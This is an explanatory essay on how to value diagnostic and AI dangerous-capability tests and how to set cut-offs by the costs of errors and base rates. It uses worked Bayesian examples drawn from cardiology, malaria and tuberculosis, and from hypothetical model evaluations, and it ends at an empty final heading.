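# What a test is worth for the decision it informs, and how to set evaluation standards by the cost of errors

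## Tests, errors and decisions: the terms needed

In the broad sense used in medicine, statistics and engineering, a test is a procedure that gives evidence on whether some condition is present. The condition may be a disease, an aircraft on a radar screen, or an AI model's ability to help someone carry out a cyberattack. Almost every test gives wrong results some of the time. Its accuracy describes how often, and researchers can measure accuracy without knowing how anyone will use the results. But a test has value only for a particular decision, because a result changes nothing until someone acts on it. The same test can be worth a great deal for one decision and nothing for another.

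The exercise electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart under exertion that doctors use to look for coronary artery disease, shows how this happens. The Institute of Medicine's primer *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, whose clinical figures date from the 1980s, puts the probability of disease at about 90% in men with the typical pattern of chest pain. An abnormal recording raises it to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most doctors would start treatment well below 76%, so they would treat these men whatever the recording showed, and the test is worth nothing for the decision to treat. If a patient's probability beforehand is 30%, the same test, with the same error rates, raises it to 67% or lowers it to 13%. A doctor whose threshold for treatment is 50% would then treat him only if the recording was abnormal.

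Even a perfect blood test for Lyme disease would add nothing where doctors diagnose the disease from the clinical picture alone, as the systematic review *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* points out. An imperfect test can still be valuable if the actions that follow it help patients. *Decision analysis for the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (2008) states that there is "no obvious association between accuracy and clinical value", so error rates alone cannot show how accurate a test needs to be. *DECIDE-Lab* (Allenbrand, 2026), a framework for choosing laboratory tests, proves the underlying rule that, leaving aside its cost, a test has an expected value above zero only if at least one possible result would change the action.

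### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do serious harm on its own or give a person or group the means to do it. Testers set the model tasks in fields such as cyberattack or biological weapons and score the results, often after adding tools or further training to bring out its full ability. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, a high score indicates a dangerous skill only if the skill weakens some obstacle on a credible path to harm. The obstacles depend on who is attempting the harm. For example, a lone amateur who learns about uranium enrichment from a model still lacks centrifuges, while a state may already have them. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model behaves as its developers and users intended, and a model that always does so can still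 be dangerous if a user intends harm.

One evaluation can inform several decisions with very different stakes. After a positive result, the developer can add safeguards to the released model, such as limits on who may use it and for what. It can also tighten security around the model's weights (the learned parameters a thief would need to run the model independently), delay the release, or stop training. A needless safeguard may annoy some users, but a needless halt to training may waste months of work. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve companies. All twelve provided for safeguards on deployment and eleven for the security of weights, while nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

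### Four outcomes and one calculation

Comparing a test's result with the truth gives four possible outcomes. A positive result is a true positive if the condition is present and a false positive, or false alarm, if it is absent. A negative result is a true negative if the condition is absent and a false negative, or miss, if it is present. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that test positive. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that test negative, so the false-positive rate is one minus the specificity.

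Finding the probability that the condition is present in a particular case requires the base rate, or prior, as well as these two figures. The prior is the probability before the test, and the posterior is the probability once the result is known.

Test 1 is a hypothetical evaluation for a dangerous capability, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Suppose that 10% of the models it tests have the capability. Among 1,000 models, 100 have it and 900 do not, and the results are as follows.

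| Test 1 | Capability present | Capability absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Negative | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 models with a positive result, 80 (47%) have the capability. Of the 830 with a negative result, 20 (2.4%) have it. A positive result therefore raises the probability that a model has the capability from 10% to 47%, which means the model is still slightly more likely to lack it. This is because models without the capability are nine times as common, so the 10% of them that test positive (90 models) outnumber the 80% of models with the capability that test positive (80 models).

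No developer has 1,000 comparable models. For a single model, the 10% is how strongly informed people suspect the capability before they test, much as the Institute of Medicine's primer treats a doctor's probability as a statement of uncertainty about one patient. The error rates are also harder to estimate than in medicine. Medical researchers compare a test with a gold standard, which Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, defines as a test with no false positives or false negatives. Dangerous capabilities have no such reference test. The 0.80 and 0.90 of test 1 are assumptions, and for a real evaluation these figures would depend heavily on judgement.

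Misses occur mostly because testers fail to bring out what a model can do. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a security benchmark. When other researchers gave the model better tools and procedures, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude from such cases that failing a task is weak evidence that a model lacks the capability, while completing it is conclusive evidence that the model has it.

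The second half of that needs a qualification, or test 1 could have no false alarms. Completing a task proves that the model can do that task, but not that it can do the harmful thing the task stands in for, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge when they discuss such stand-ins. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. A separate trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage procedure. The trial used models from mid-2025, and a null result in 153 people does not prove that the effect was zero. But an evaluator who had counted good protocols as proof of practical help might well have raised a false alarm.

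### Why counts help, and what the formula adds

People are bad at this calculation when the figures are percentages. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer told 24 experienced physicians that 0.3% of patients had colon cancer, and that a screening test had a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 3%. When asked for the probability of cancer after a positive result, the physicians gave answers from 1% to 99%, but the correct answer is about 5%. According to *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, 16 of another 24 physicians answered correctly when given the same facts as counts of patients.

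People often confuse a test's sensitivity with the posterior probability. In a study cited in *Explaining computation of predictive values*, 95 of 100 physicians put the probability of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 70–80%, when it was 7.8%. Their estimate is close to the share of cancers that a mammogram detects, which suggests that they gave the sensitivity instead. Stating the problem in counts rather than probabilities helps, but most answers are still wrong. Across 35 studies that *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* draws on, about 24% of answers were correct with counts, against 4% with probabilities.

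The general rule behind the table is Bayes' theorem. For a positive result on test 1 it gives

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.10} = 0.47.$$

A second form of the theorem separates what the test contributes from what people believed beforehand. It uses odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. It also uses the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable a result is when the condition is present than when it is absent. Then

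$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

For test 1, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.10, or 8, and a negative result has one of 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22. The prior odds are 1 to 9. A positive result makes them 8 to 9, which is again a probability of 47%, and a negative result makes them 2 to 81, which is a probability of 2.4%.

The odds form makes it easy to redo the calculation for the same test with a different base rate. If only 1% of models had the capability, a positive result on test 1 would raise the probability to 7.5%. If half of them had it, a positive result would raise the probability to 89%, and a negative one would lower it to 18%. A negative result can therefore be very reassuring or not reassuring at all, depending on how probable the capability seemed before the test.

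All this treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed, but they are only roughly so. The Institute of Medicine's primer lists thirteen studies of CT scans used to find whether lung cancer has spread within the chest. Sensitivity ranged from 0.29 to 0.95 and the false-positive rate from 0.02 to 0.54. Some of this variation comes from the choice of patients, since a test looks better when researchers try it on very ill patients and healthy volunteers. Habibzadeh also cites a review of 416 studies in which specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity hardly changed. There is little reason to expect the sensitivity and specificity of AI evaluations to vary less.

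### What the errors cost

Error rates count mistakes without weighting them by their consequences, so two more quantities are needed. C is the net cost of acting when the condition is absent, such as the side effects of an unnecessary treatment or the delay to a harmless model. B is the net benefit of acting when the condition is present. B is also the cost of a miss, because missing the condition means forgoing that benefit. B and C must be in the same unit, which can be money, life expectancy or a measure of the patient's preferences, according to the Institute of Medicine's primer.

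B is a net benefit, though it is easy to mistake for the whole harm that the condition could cause. If a safeguard would prevent only half of that harm, B is that half minus the cost of the safeguard. A weak safeguard therefore has a small B even when the condition could cause great harm.

The cost ratio, L = B/C, is the number of needless actions that are as bad as one miss. If L is 9, a decision-maker would accept up to nine needless actions to avoid one miss.

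### Three meanings of "threshold"

The word "threshold" has at least three uses in this field, and they refer to different kinds of thing.

The action threshold is a probability. If the condition has probability p, acting brings an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Acting is better when the benefit is larger, which happens when p exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{C}{C+B} = \frac{1}{1+L}.$$

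If a miss and a needless action are equally bad, the action threshold is 50%. The threshold falls as misses become worse relative to needless actions. The primer's example is a suspected blood clot in the lung, in a patient whose allergy rules out the definitive test. Many physicians would give anticoagulants at a probability of 5 to 10%, which implies that they consider one untreated clot as bad as 9 to 19 needless treatments. Pauker and Kassirer introduced this reasoning to medicine in the 1970s. Their paper *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extended it to the choice among withholding treatment, testing further and treating at once.

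Many tests yield a number on a scale, and someone has to choose the cut-off, the score at which a result counts as positive. On the exercise electrocardiogram, the number is the depression of one segment of the trace, in millimetres. A cut-off of 1 mm detects many more patients with heart disease than a cut-off of 2.5 mm, but it also raises many more false alarms. Sensitivity and specificity therefore describe a test at a given cut-off, and both would change for test 1 if its designers moved the cut-off.

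*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines capability thresholds as capabilities, set in advance, at which additional safety measures become necessary. Under the OpenAI policy in METR's comparison, a model reaches one such threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. This threshold describes what a model can do, without specifying a score or a probability.

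Test 1 involves all three. The capability threshold defines what counts as having the capability, the cut-off defines which scores count as positive, and the action threshold defines how probable the capability must be before the developer acts. Problems arise when one is used in place of another. For example, a policy that requires safeguards "when the model reaches the threshold" doesn't specify how sure the developer must be that the model has reached it. The developer can then treat a score below the cut-off as proof that the capability is absent, even though the posterior probability that it is present may be 2.4% or 18% after a negative result, depending on the base rate.

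Suppose a developer would add safeguards at any probability above 5% but would stop training only above 60%. Before the test the probability is 10%, so the developer would add safeguards and continue training. A negative result on test 1 lowers the probability to 2.4%, which is below the developer's threshold for safeguards. A positive result raises it to 47%, and the developer would still add them. Training continues in either case, so the developer has no reason to run test 1 to decide whether to stop training.

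## Working out what a test is worth for a given decision

Knowing that a result could change a decision does not show how much the test is worth. To find out, the decision-maker compares deciding with the test and deciding without it, in four steps:

1. List the possible actions, and put a value on each one when the condition is present and when it is absent.
2. Find the action with the highest expected value at the base rate, before any test.
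3. Work out the posterior probability after each possible result, and find the best action at that probability.
4. Average the values from step 3, weighting each by the probability of the result, and subtract the value from step 2.

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* calculates it for a man with chronic pancreatitis, a painful inflammation of the pancreas. He expected to live 20 years, and to him 20 years in pain were as good as 12 years without it. Surgery would kill 5% of such patients and relieve the pain of about 60%. A survivor could therefore expect the equivalent of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 12 = 16.8 pain-free years. Allowing for the deaths brings this down to 16.0, compared with 12 without surgery. (The published figure for surgery as a whole is 16.8, which seems to omit the deaths.) His surgeons had been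 unenthusiastic because of the death rate, but the calculation convinced them.

If a stands for an action, r for a result and U for the value of an outcome, the test is worth

$$V = \sum_r P(r)\,\max_a E[U(a)\mid r] \;-\; \max_a E[U(a)].$$

Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, set out this difference in 1966 as the value of information. He argued that the value of reducing an uncertainty depends on the consequences as well as the probabilities. The value is never below zero for someone who uses the result well, because they can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, 2026).

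### Deriving the action threshold

When the only choice is whether to act, steps 2 and 3 amount to comparing a probability with the action threshold. The derivation by de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, starts from four values, one for each combination of acting or waiting with the condition present or absent. At the threshold, acting and waiting have the same expected value:

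$$p\,U_{\text{act, present}} + (1-p)\,U_{\text{act, absent}} = p\,U_{\text{wait, present}} + (1-p)\,U_{\text{wait, absent}}.$$

Collecting the terms gives

$$p\,(U_{\text{act, present}} - U_{\text{wait, present}}) = (1-p)\,(U_{\text{wait, absent}} - U_{\text{act, absent}}).$$

The bracket on the left is B and the bracket on the right is C, which gives the formula p* = C/(C + B).

Only these two differences matter, because harm that will happen whether or not anyone acts appears on both sides and cancels out. For example, in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) studied how clinics in rural Burkina Faso should treat fever. They estimated that untreated malaria adds 0.14 percentage points to the risk of death for patients aged five or over, and cautiously assumed that the drugs kill 1 patient in 10,000, or 0.01%. C is then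 0.01 and B is 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.13, so the action threshold is 0.01/0.14, or 7.1%. For children under five, untreated malaria adds 3.7 points to the risk, and the threshold falls to 0.3%. Both thresholds are based only on deaths.

### Three decisions about one model

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. The developer can run test 1 before deciding whether to add a cheap safeguard, delay the release, or cancel the model. In the table, C is 1 for each action, and the values of B are assumptions.

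| Action | B | p* | Best choice without the test | After a positive result (47%) | After a negative result (2.4%) | Worth of test 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a safeguard | 99 | 1% | Add it | Add it | Add it | 0 |
| Delay the release | 4 | 20% | Release | Delay | Release | 0.23 |
| Cancel the model | 1 | 50% | Keep it | Keep it | Keep it | 0 |

Each row has its own unit, which is the cost of one needless action of that kind. The 99 means that adding the safeguard does 99 times as much good when the capability is present as it does harm when the capability is absent. It does not mean that the safeguard prevents more harm than cancelling would, because a needless cancellation would cost far more money than a needless safeguard.

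The 0.23 follows from counts for 1,000 such models. Without the test, delaying them all would bring a benefit of 100 × 4 = 400 at a cost of 900, so the developer would release them all. If it delayed only the 170 that test positive, 80 delays would be justified, for a benefit of 320, and 90 would be needless, at a cost of 90. The net gain is 230, or 0.23 per model. If a needless delay costs $10 million, the test is worth $2.3 million for this decision.

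Test 1 is not quite good enough to help the developer decide whether to cancel a model. Cancelling the 170 models would gain 80 and lose 90, so the developer is better off keeping a model even after a positive result.

The test is worth nothing for the safeguard decision, because the developer does best to ignore the result and add the safeguard every time. Adding it only after a positive result would avoid 810 needless safeguards but miss 20 dangerous models, a loss of 20 × 99 = 1,980. Compared with always adding the safeguard, that is a net loss of 1.17 per model. Bisoffi and colleagues cite studies in Africa in which health workers did ignore malaria test results and went on treating patients who had tested negative. Whether that was a mistake depends on how probable malaria was in those patients after the negative result.

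A perfect test would be worth 0.90 per model for the safeguard, because it would spare the 900 harmless models a needless one. It would be worth 0.40 per model for the delay and 0.10 for cancellation, because it would identify the 100 dangerous models. No test can be worth more for these decisions. Test 1 provides a little over half of the possible value for the delay but none for the safeguard, so a developer who wanted to stop adding safeguards to harmless models would need a test that misses fewer dangerous ones.

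The three choices affect one another, although the table treats them as separate. If the safeguard is in place and already prevents most of the harm, delaying the release prevents less, so B for the delay should be only the benefit it adds to the safeguard's. Using the whole harm in every row would make both the delay and the test look more valuable than they are.

### The base rates at which a test is useful

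Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold of 1975, which is the action threshold for treating a patient, assumes that no further test is available. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, they derived two more thresholds for doctors who have a test, which is useful only when the probability of disease lies between them. Below the testing threshold, even a positive result would leave the probability too low to justify treatment, so the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, even a negative result would leave it high enough to justify treatment, so the doctor should treat without testing.

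If the test is free and harmless, the formulas in de Rooij and colleagues reduce to

$$p_{\text{testing}} = \frac{(1-\text{Sp})\,C}{(1-\text{Sp})\,C + \text{Se}\,B}, \qquad p_{\text{test-treatment}} = \frac{\text{Sp}\,C}{\text{Sp}\,C + (1-\text{Se})\,B},$$

where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. For the delay, test 1 gives 0.1/(0.1 + 3.2) = 3.0% and 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8) = 52.9%. Odds give the same answer with less work: divide the odds at the action threshold by the likelihood ratio of a positive result to get the testing threshold, and by that of a negative result to get the other. The delay's action threshold of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Dividing by 8 gives 1 to 32, which is 3.0%.

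Within this range, the value of test 1 rises from zero at a base rate of 3.0% to 0.56 at 20%, then falls back to zero at 52.9%. The peak is at the action threshold, where the developer would be indifferent between delaying and releasing without the test. At a base rate of 50%, where people often suppose a test is most useful, test 1 is worth only 0.05 for the delay. The useful range runs from 0.13% to 4.3% for the safeguard and from 11% to 82% for cancelling. A base rate of 10% is above the safeguard's range and just below the range for cancelling.

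The same formulas apply to the exercise electrocardiogram, which has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.15. With a treatment threshold of 50%, the test is useful at base rates from about 18% to 74%. Men with typical chest pain, whose base rate is 90%, are above this range, which is why neither result changes their treatment. A patient at 30% is well inside it, so the result can change treatment.

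The severity of a patient's illness can matter as much as the accuracy of the test. de Rooij and colleagues report thresholds for tuberculosis in hospital patients with HIV, which researchers in South Africa estimated from doctors' choices in hypothetical cases. For a stable patient, the treatment threshold was a 79.6% probability of tuberculosis, and a rapid molecular test was useful at probabilities from 8.2% to 97%. For an unstable patient, who might die while waiting, the treatment threshold was 3.4%, and the same test was useful from 0.08% to 23%. If both had a 40% probability of tuberculosis, a doctor should test the stable patient and treat the unstable one immediately.

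Bisoffi and colleagues did the calculation for four groups of patients with fever, using data from earlier studies of 5,220 patients. Counting only deaths, they found the following.

| Patients with fever | Probability that malaria is the cause | Range in which the rapid test is useful | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under five, dry season | 3.2% | 0.08% to 3.1% | Treat without testing |
| Under five, rainy season | 63.1% | 0.2% to 3.2% | Treat without testing |
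| Five or over, dry season | 1.7% | 1.8% to 89.9% | Neither test nor treat |
| Five or over, rainy season | 25.1% | 3.0% to 60.9% | Test, and treat if positive |

The official guidance was to test everyone, treat the positives and leave the negatives untreated. By these figures, that rule was right for one group in four. Small errors in the estimates would reverse two of the verdicts, since 3.2% is barely above 3.1% and 1.7% is barely below 1.8%. But testing and not testing have the same expected value at either edge of the range, so someone who chooses wrongly near an edge loses almost nothing.

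### Subtracting the test's own cost and risk

Few tests are free. If test 1 costs 0.10 in the same units (a tenth of a needless delay), its net worth for the delay falls from 0.23 to 0.13. The useful range also shrinks at both ends, from 3.0–52.9% to about 6–47%. At a cost of 0.56 or more there is no range left, because the test is never worth more than that at any base rate. Bisoffi and colleagues call this limit the maximal test cost. For a test with two possible results it equals

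$$\frac{BC}{B+C}\,(\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1).$$

A very accurate test can therefore be a bad purchase when little depends on the decision.

In Burkina Faso the rapid test cost €0.71. To compare costs with deaths, the researchers valued preventing a death at €3,150 in their main calculation. The recommended drugs cost €2 for a patient aged five or over. Adding that to C and subtracting it from B raised the treatment threshold for these patients from 7.1% to 52.5%. In the rainy season, even at the most favourable base rate, the test would have been worth buying only if it cost less than €0.64. So the best choice for the group that should have had the test was now neither to test nor to treat with those drugs. But an older combination of drugs, which had been about as effective in the area, cost only €0.14 and lowered the threshold to 10.3%. Since the probability of malaria was 25.1%, the best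 choice was to give everyone the cheaper drugs without a test.

The patients, the disease and the accuracy of the test were the same, and only the prices differed. Many people would object to valuing a life at €3,150, and a higher figure would move the thresholds back towards those based on deaths alone.

A test can also do harm directly. Pauker and Kassirer included the risk of the test in their thresholds because some tests are invasive. de Rooij and colleagues note that it may be better not to use a costly or harmful test even inside the range, particularly when the probability is just above the testing threshold. A doctor can then wait to see whether the patient gets worse. For an AI developer, the burdens of testing would include staff time, computing time and any weeks the evaluation delays the release.

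### When one test beats another for every decision

All these values depend on the decision, but some tests can be ranked without specifying one. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) treats one test as more informative than another if a person using the first can do at least as well as with the second in every decision problem, whatever the losses.

For a condition that is either present or absent, two tests that are each either positive or negative can be compared by their posteriors. One test is at least as good as the other for every decision if and only if its posterior is at least as high after a positive result and at least as low after a negative one. At a base rate of 10%, test 1 gives a posterior of 47% after a positive result and 2.4% after a negative one. A test with the error rates of the exercise electrocardiogram would give 34% and 3.8%. Both figures lie between those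 of test 1, so test 1 is at least as good for every decision.

*Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) gives the proof and an intuitive reason for it, which is that the weaker test is equivalent to a garbled version of the better one. Someone with test 1's results could imitate the weaker test by randomly switching one in seven positives to negative and one in 14 negatives to positive. This would raise the false-positive rate from 0.10 to 0.15 and lower the sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70. Random switching adds no information about the model, so nobody could gain by having the weaker test instead.

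A test can be more sensitive than another and still be worse for every decision. A test with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.50 catches more of the dangerous models than test 1 does. But its posteriors, 16% after a positive result and 3.2% after a negative one, again lie between test 1's. A developer could catch as many dangerous models with test 1 by treating some of its negatives, chosen at random, as positives.

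Most pairs of tests fail the criterion in both directions. Suppose a sensitive test has sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.60, and a strict test has sensitivity 0.40 and specificity 0.99. The sensitive test gives a posterior of 21% after a positive result and 0.9% after a negative one. The strict test gives 82% and 6.3%. Designers could get tests roughly like these by moving test 1's cut-off. With the same base rate and three decisions as before, the tests are worth the following.

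| Decision | Sensitive test | Test 1 | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a safeguard (p* = 1%) | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay the release (p* = 20%) | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Cancel the model (p* = 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

Each test is best for a different decision. Only the sensitive test misses few enough dangerous models for a developer to safely omit the safeguard after a negative result, and only a positive result on the strict test would justify cancelling.

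Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) showed that when there are only two possible states, two tests can be compared entirely in terms of the two kinds of error. Accuracy alone can therefore sometimes settle which test is better, though this is rarer with more states. In one of Blackwell's 1951 examples, which had three states, an arbitrarily small change in the weaker test's probabilities destroyed the ranking. The same could easily happen with a capability that a model may have fully, partly or not at all. Even where the ranking holds, it ignores price, so the lower-ranked test may still be the better one to buy.

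### Reassurance, research and records

One objection is that people also test for reasons other than informing a decision. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, a 2026 review, reports that clinicians order many low-value scans to relieve their own anxiety. *Why Most Australians Consider It Valuable to Find Harmless Abnormalities* (2026) found that most participants saw value in a test that turned up something harmless, citing reassurance and insight into their own bodies. Health economists call this the "value of knowing". According to *Cost-effectiveness, pharmaceutical pricing and the value flower* (2026), part of it comes from better treatment choices or changes in behaviour, but people may also value a predictive test that has no immediate consequence for treatment.

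None of this conflicts with the calculation, provided that each benefit is counted in the right place. Better treatment and changed behaviour result from further decisions, each with its own B, C and threshold. For example, a patient might decide to write a will after a bad prognosis, and the doctor's treatment threshold doesn't account for that decision. Peace of mind that changes no decision is a direct benefit of the test, so it belongs in the sum with the test's price and risks.

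It should be counted at its actual size, though, which may be small or even negative. *GPs' perspectives on diagnostic testing in children with persistent non-specific symptoms* (2024), drawing on earlier research, reports no evidence that a negative result reassures patients, and says that such a result may make them more anxious and leave them feeling dismissed. Perhaps people overestimate how much better a result will make them feel. The Australian survey is about what people value, while the GP study cites research on how patients respond, so both can be right.

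Tests used in research also inform decisions. *From More to Better* (2026), on experiments with digital products, points out that not every evaluation needs to determine whether a model launches. An evaluation of one debugging task may help developers find and fix a weakness in a coding agent. They are then deciding which weakness to work on next, and an error mostly wastes engineering time. A test may be excellent for that decision even if it is useless for deciding whether to launch.

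A record is worth something if it may improve a later decision. Suppose a developer tests a model it already intends to release, to get a baseline for the next one. If the baseline has a 50% chance of improving a later decision by 0.10, it adds 0.05 to the test's worth today. But it is easy to justify almost any test by inventing later decisions. One safeguard is to say in advance who will decide what, and which result would change their mind. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends specifying which decisions depend on an AI evaluation before building it, and asking whether the result will be the only basis for them.

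In the guide's worked example, experts consider the test result alongside what they already know before deciding whether to allow deployment. What matters then is the test's marginal value, which Amin and colleagues define as the improvement over deciding with everything else the decision-maker knows. The marginal value can be far smaller than the value of the test alone if the test mostly repeats what the experts had already seen. It can also be larger. For a very rare disease, for example, two independent pieces of evidence may each be too weak to justify treatment but strong enough together. People who mistake repeated evidence for new evidence can make worse decisions with a test than without it.

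A test also has value for a decision only if someone makes that decision. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluating a firm's AI agents has value only through repairs that depend on the findings. It followed one deployment for five months, during which the firm received findings every fortnight but changed the system in production only three times. The firm probably learned what to repair faster than its engineers could repair it, although bundling many repairs into each release would have produced the same pattern. If repairs were the bottleneck, another evaluation would have added little until the firm could act on the findings it already had.

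## Setting the cut-off from the costs and the base rate

Test 1 is useless for two of the three decisions at its present cut-off, but its designers could choose a different one. Most evaluations produce a score, such as the share of tasks a model completes. Suppose test 1 scores models out of 100, and models without the capability average 40 points while models with it average 61. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of each group score within 10 points of its average. Because the groups overlap, any cut-off misclassifies some models. Test 1's present cut-off of 53 catches 80% of the dangerous models and raises false alarms on 10% of the harmless ones. A cut-off of 45 would catch 95% but raise false alarms on 31%.

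The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade for every cut-off by plotting sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. At the bottom left, the cut-off is so high that no model tests positive. As the cut-off falls, the curve climbs to the top right, where every model tests positive. A worthless test gives a diagonal line, because harmless and dangerous models are equally likely to test positive. A better test has a curve that bows towards the top left corner, which represents a test that catches every dangerous model with no false alarms. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, trace the method to radar in the Second World War, where operators had to pick out targets from clutter.

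The area under the curve, 0.93 for test 1, is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on the cut-off, so it can't be used to choose one. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) recommends it for the early development of a test, when nobody has worked out the costs and the test doesn't need a cut-off yet.

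### The rule for the best cut-off

McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) pointed out to doctors that decision theory could set cut-offs objectively. The rule follows from the odds form of Bayes' theorem. Acting is better than waiting when the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of the score exceed C/B, the action threshold written as odds. With a base rate of p, a score should therefore count as positive when

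$$\text{likelihood ratio of the score} > \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{C}{B}.$$

The right-hand side is the required likelihood ratio. For the delay, at a base rate of 10%, it is 9 × 1/4 = 2.25. If higher scores are always stronger evidence of the capability, one cut-off is enough, set at the score where the likelihood ratio reaches the required value.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives the same rule for deploying an AI model. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, the developer should deploy only when the likelihood ratio is below 1/100.

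The likelihood ratio in this rule is for one exact score, whereas Test 1's likelihood ratio of 8 is for a positive result, which could be any score above 53. A score exactly at the cut-off has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. At a base rate of 10%, a model with that score has a 15% probability of having the capability, compared with 47% for all positives. A developer who knows the exact score should use it, because "positive" covers both scores barely above the cut-off and scores that are very strong evidence.

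The same rule describes a slope on the ROC curve. Lowering the cut-off slightly catches a few more dangerous models, each worth B, and raises a few more false alarms, each costing C. It is worth doing as long as

$$p\,B \times (\text{extra sensitivity}) > (1-p)\,C \times (\text{extra false-positive rate}).$$

The slope of the ROC curve is the extra sensitivity divided by the extra false-positive rate. The best cut-off is the point where the slope has fallen to the required likelihood ratio. The slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio of the score there (Kaivanto, 2025, *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*), so comparing either one with the required ratio gives the same cut-off. A high required ratio puts the cut-off on the steep part of the curve near the bottom left, where false alarms are rare, and a low one puts it on the flat part near the top right, where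 misses are rare.

### Three cut-offs for one test

Finding the cut-off itself requires some assumption about how scores vary. Signal detection theory usually starts with the one made here, that both groups have normal curves of equal width. A single number, d′, then describes how well the test separates them. It is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Anyone who knows a test's error rates at one cut-off can calculate it as

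$$d' = z(\text{sensitivity}) - z(\text{false-positive rate}),$$

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses this formula to study whether language models act when they should. For test 1, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, which is why the averages are 21 points apart.

If k is the required likelihood ratio, the best cut-off is

$$x^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{\ln k}{d'},$$

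in standard deviations above the average of the harmless models. The first term is the midpoint between the two averages, and the second moves the cut-off up or down from there according to the costs and the base rate. With the base rate still at 10%, the three decisions need very different cut-offs.

| Decision | Required likelihood ratio | Best cut-off (points) | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Worth at this cut-off | Worth at test 1's cut-off |
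|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a safeguard | 0.09 | 39 | 98.6% | 52.7% | 0.285 | 0 |
| Delay the release | 2.25 | 54 | 75.2% | 7.4% | 0.234 | 0.230 |
| Cancel the model | 9 | 61 | 51.1% | 1.8% | 0.035 | 0 |

The safeguard decision gains most from the change in cut-off. The test is useful even with a false-positive rate of 52.7%, because without it the developer would add the safeguard to every model. Among 1,000 models, the test now spares 426 of the 900 harmless ones and misses an average of 1.4 of the 100 dangerous ones. If each miss counts as 99 and each unneeded safeguard avoided counts as 1, the net gain is 426 − 141 = 285. For the decision to cancel, the test now has some value because only very high scores count as positive, but a test that catches half the dangerous models still provides only about a third of the value of a perfect test. The decision to delay hardly gains, since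 test 1's cut-off was already close to the best one.

The developer can run the test once and use all three cut-offs. A model that scores 45 has a 3% probability of having the capability, so the developer should add the safeguard and release the model on schedule. At 57 points the probability is 30%, which justifies a delay as well as the safeguard. At 65 points it is 70%, which is high enough to justify cancelling the release.

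Moderate errors in the costs reduce the test's value only slightly. If the developer thought a missed delay was as bad as eight needless ones, when the true figure was four, the cut-off would be about three points too low. The test would then be worth 0.218 for the delay instead of 0.234.

Errors in the assumed curves can matter much more, particularly for the safeguard. Its cut-off depends on dangerous models almost never getting low scores, but they would get low scores if testers failed to bring out their abilities. If that happened to 5% of dangerous models, and they scored just like harmless ones, the test would be worth only about 0.085 for the safeguard, even at the best cut-off. If it happened to 10%, the likelihood ratio could never fall below 0.10. Leaving out the safeguard requires a ratio below 0.09, so the test would again be useless for that decision. The value of 0.285 is therefore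 credible only if testers can reliably bring out a model's abilities.

### What the default cut-offs assume

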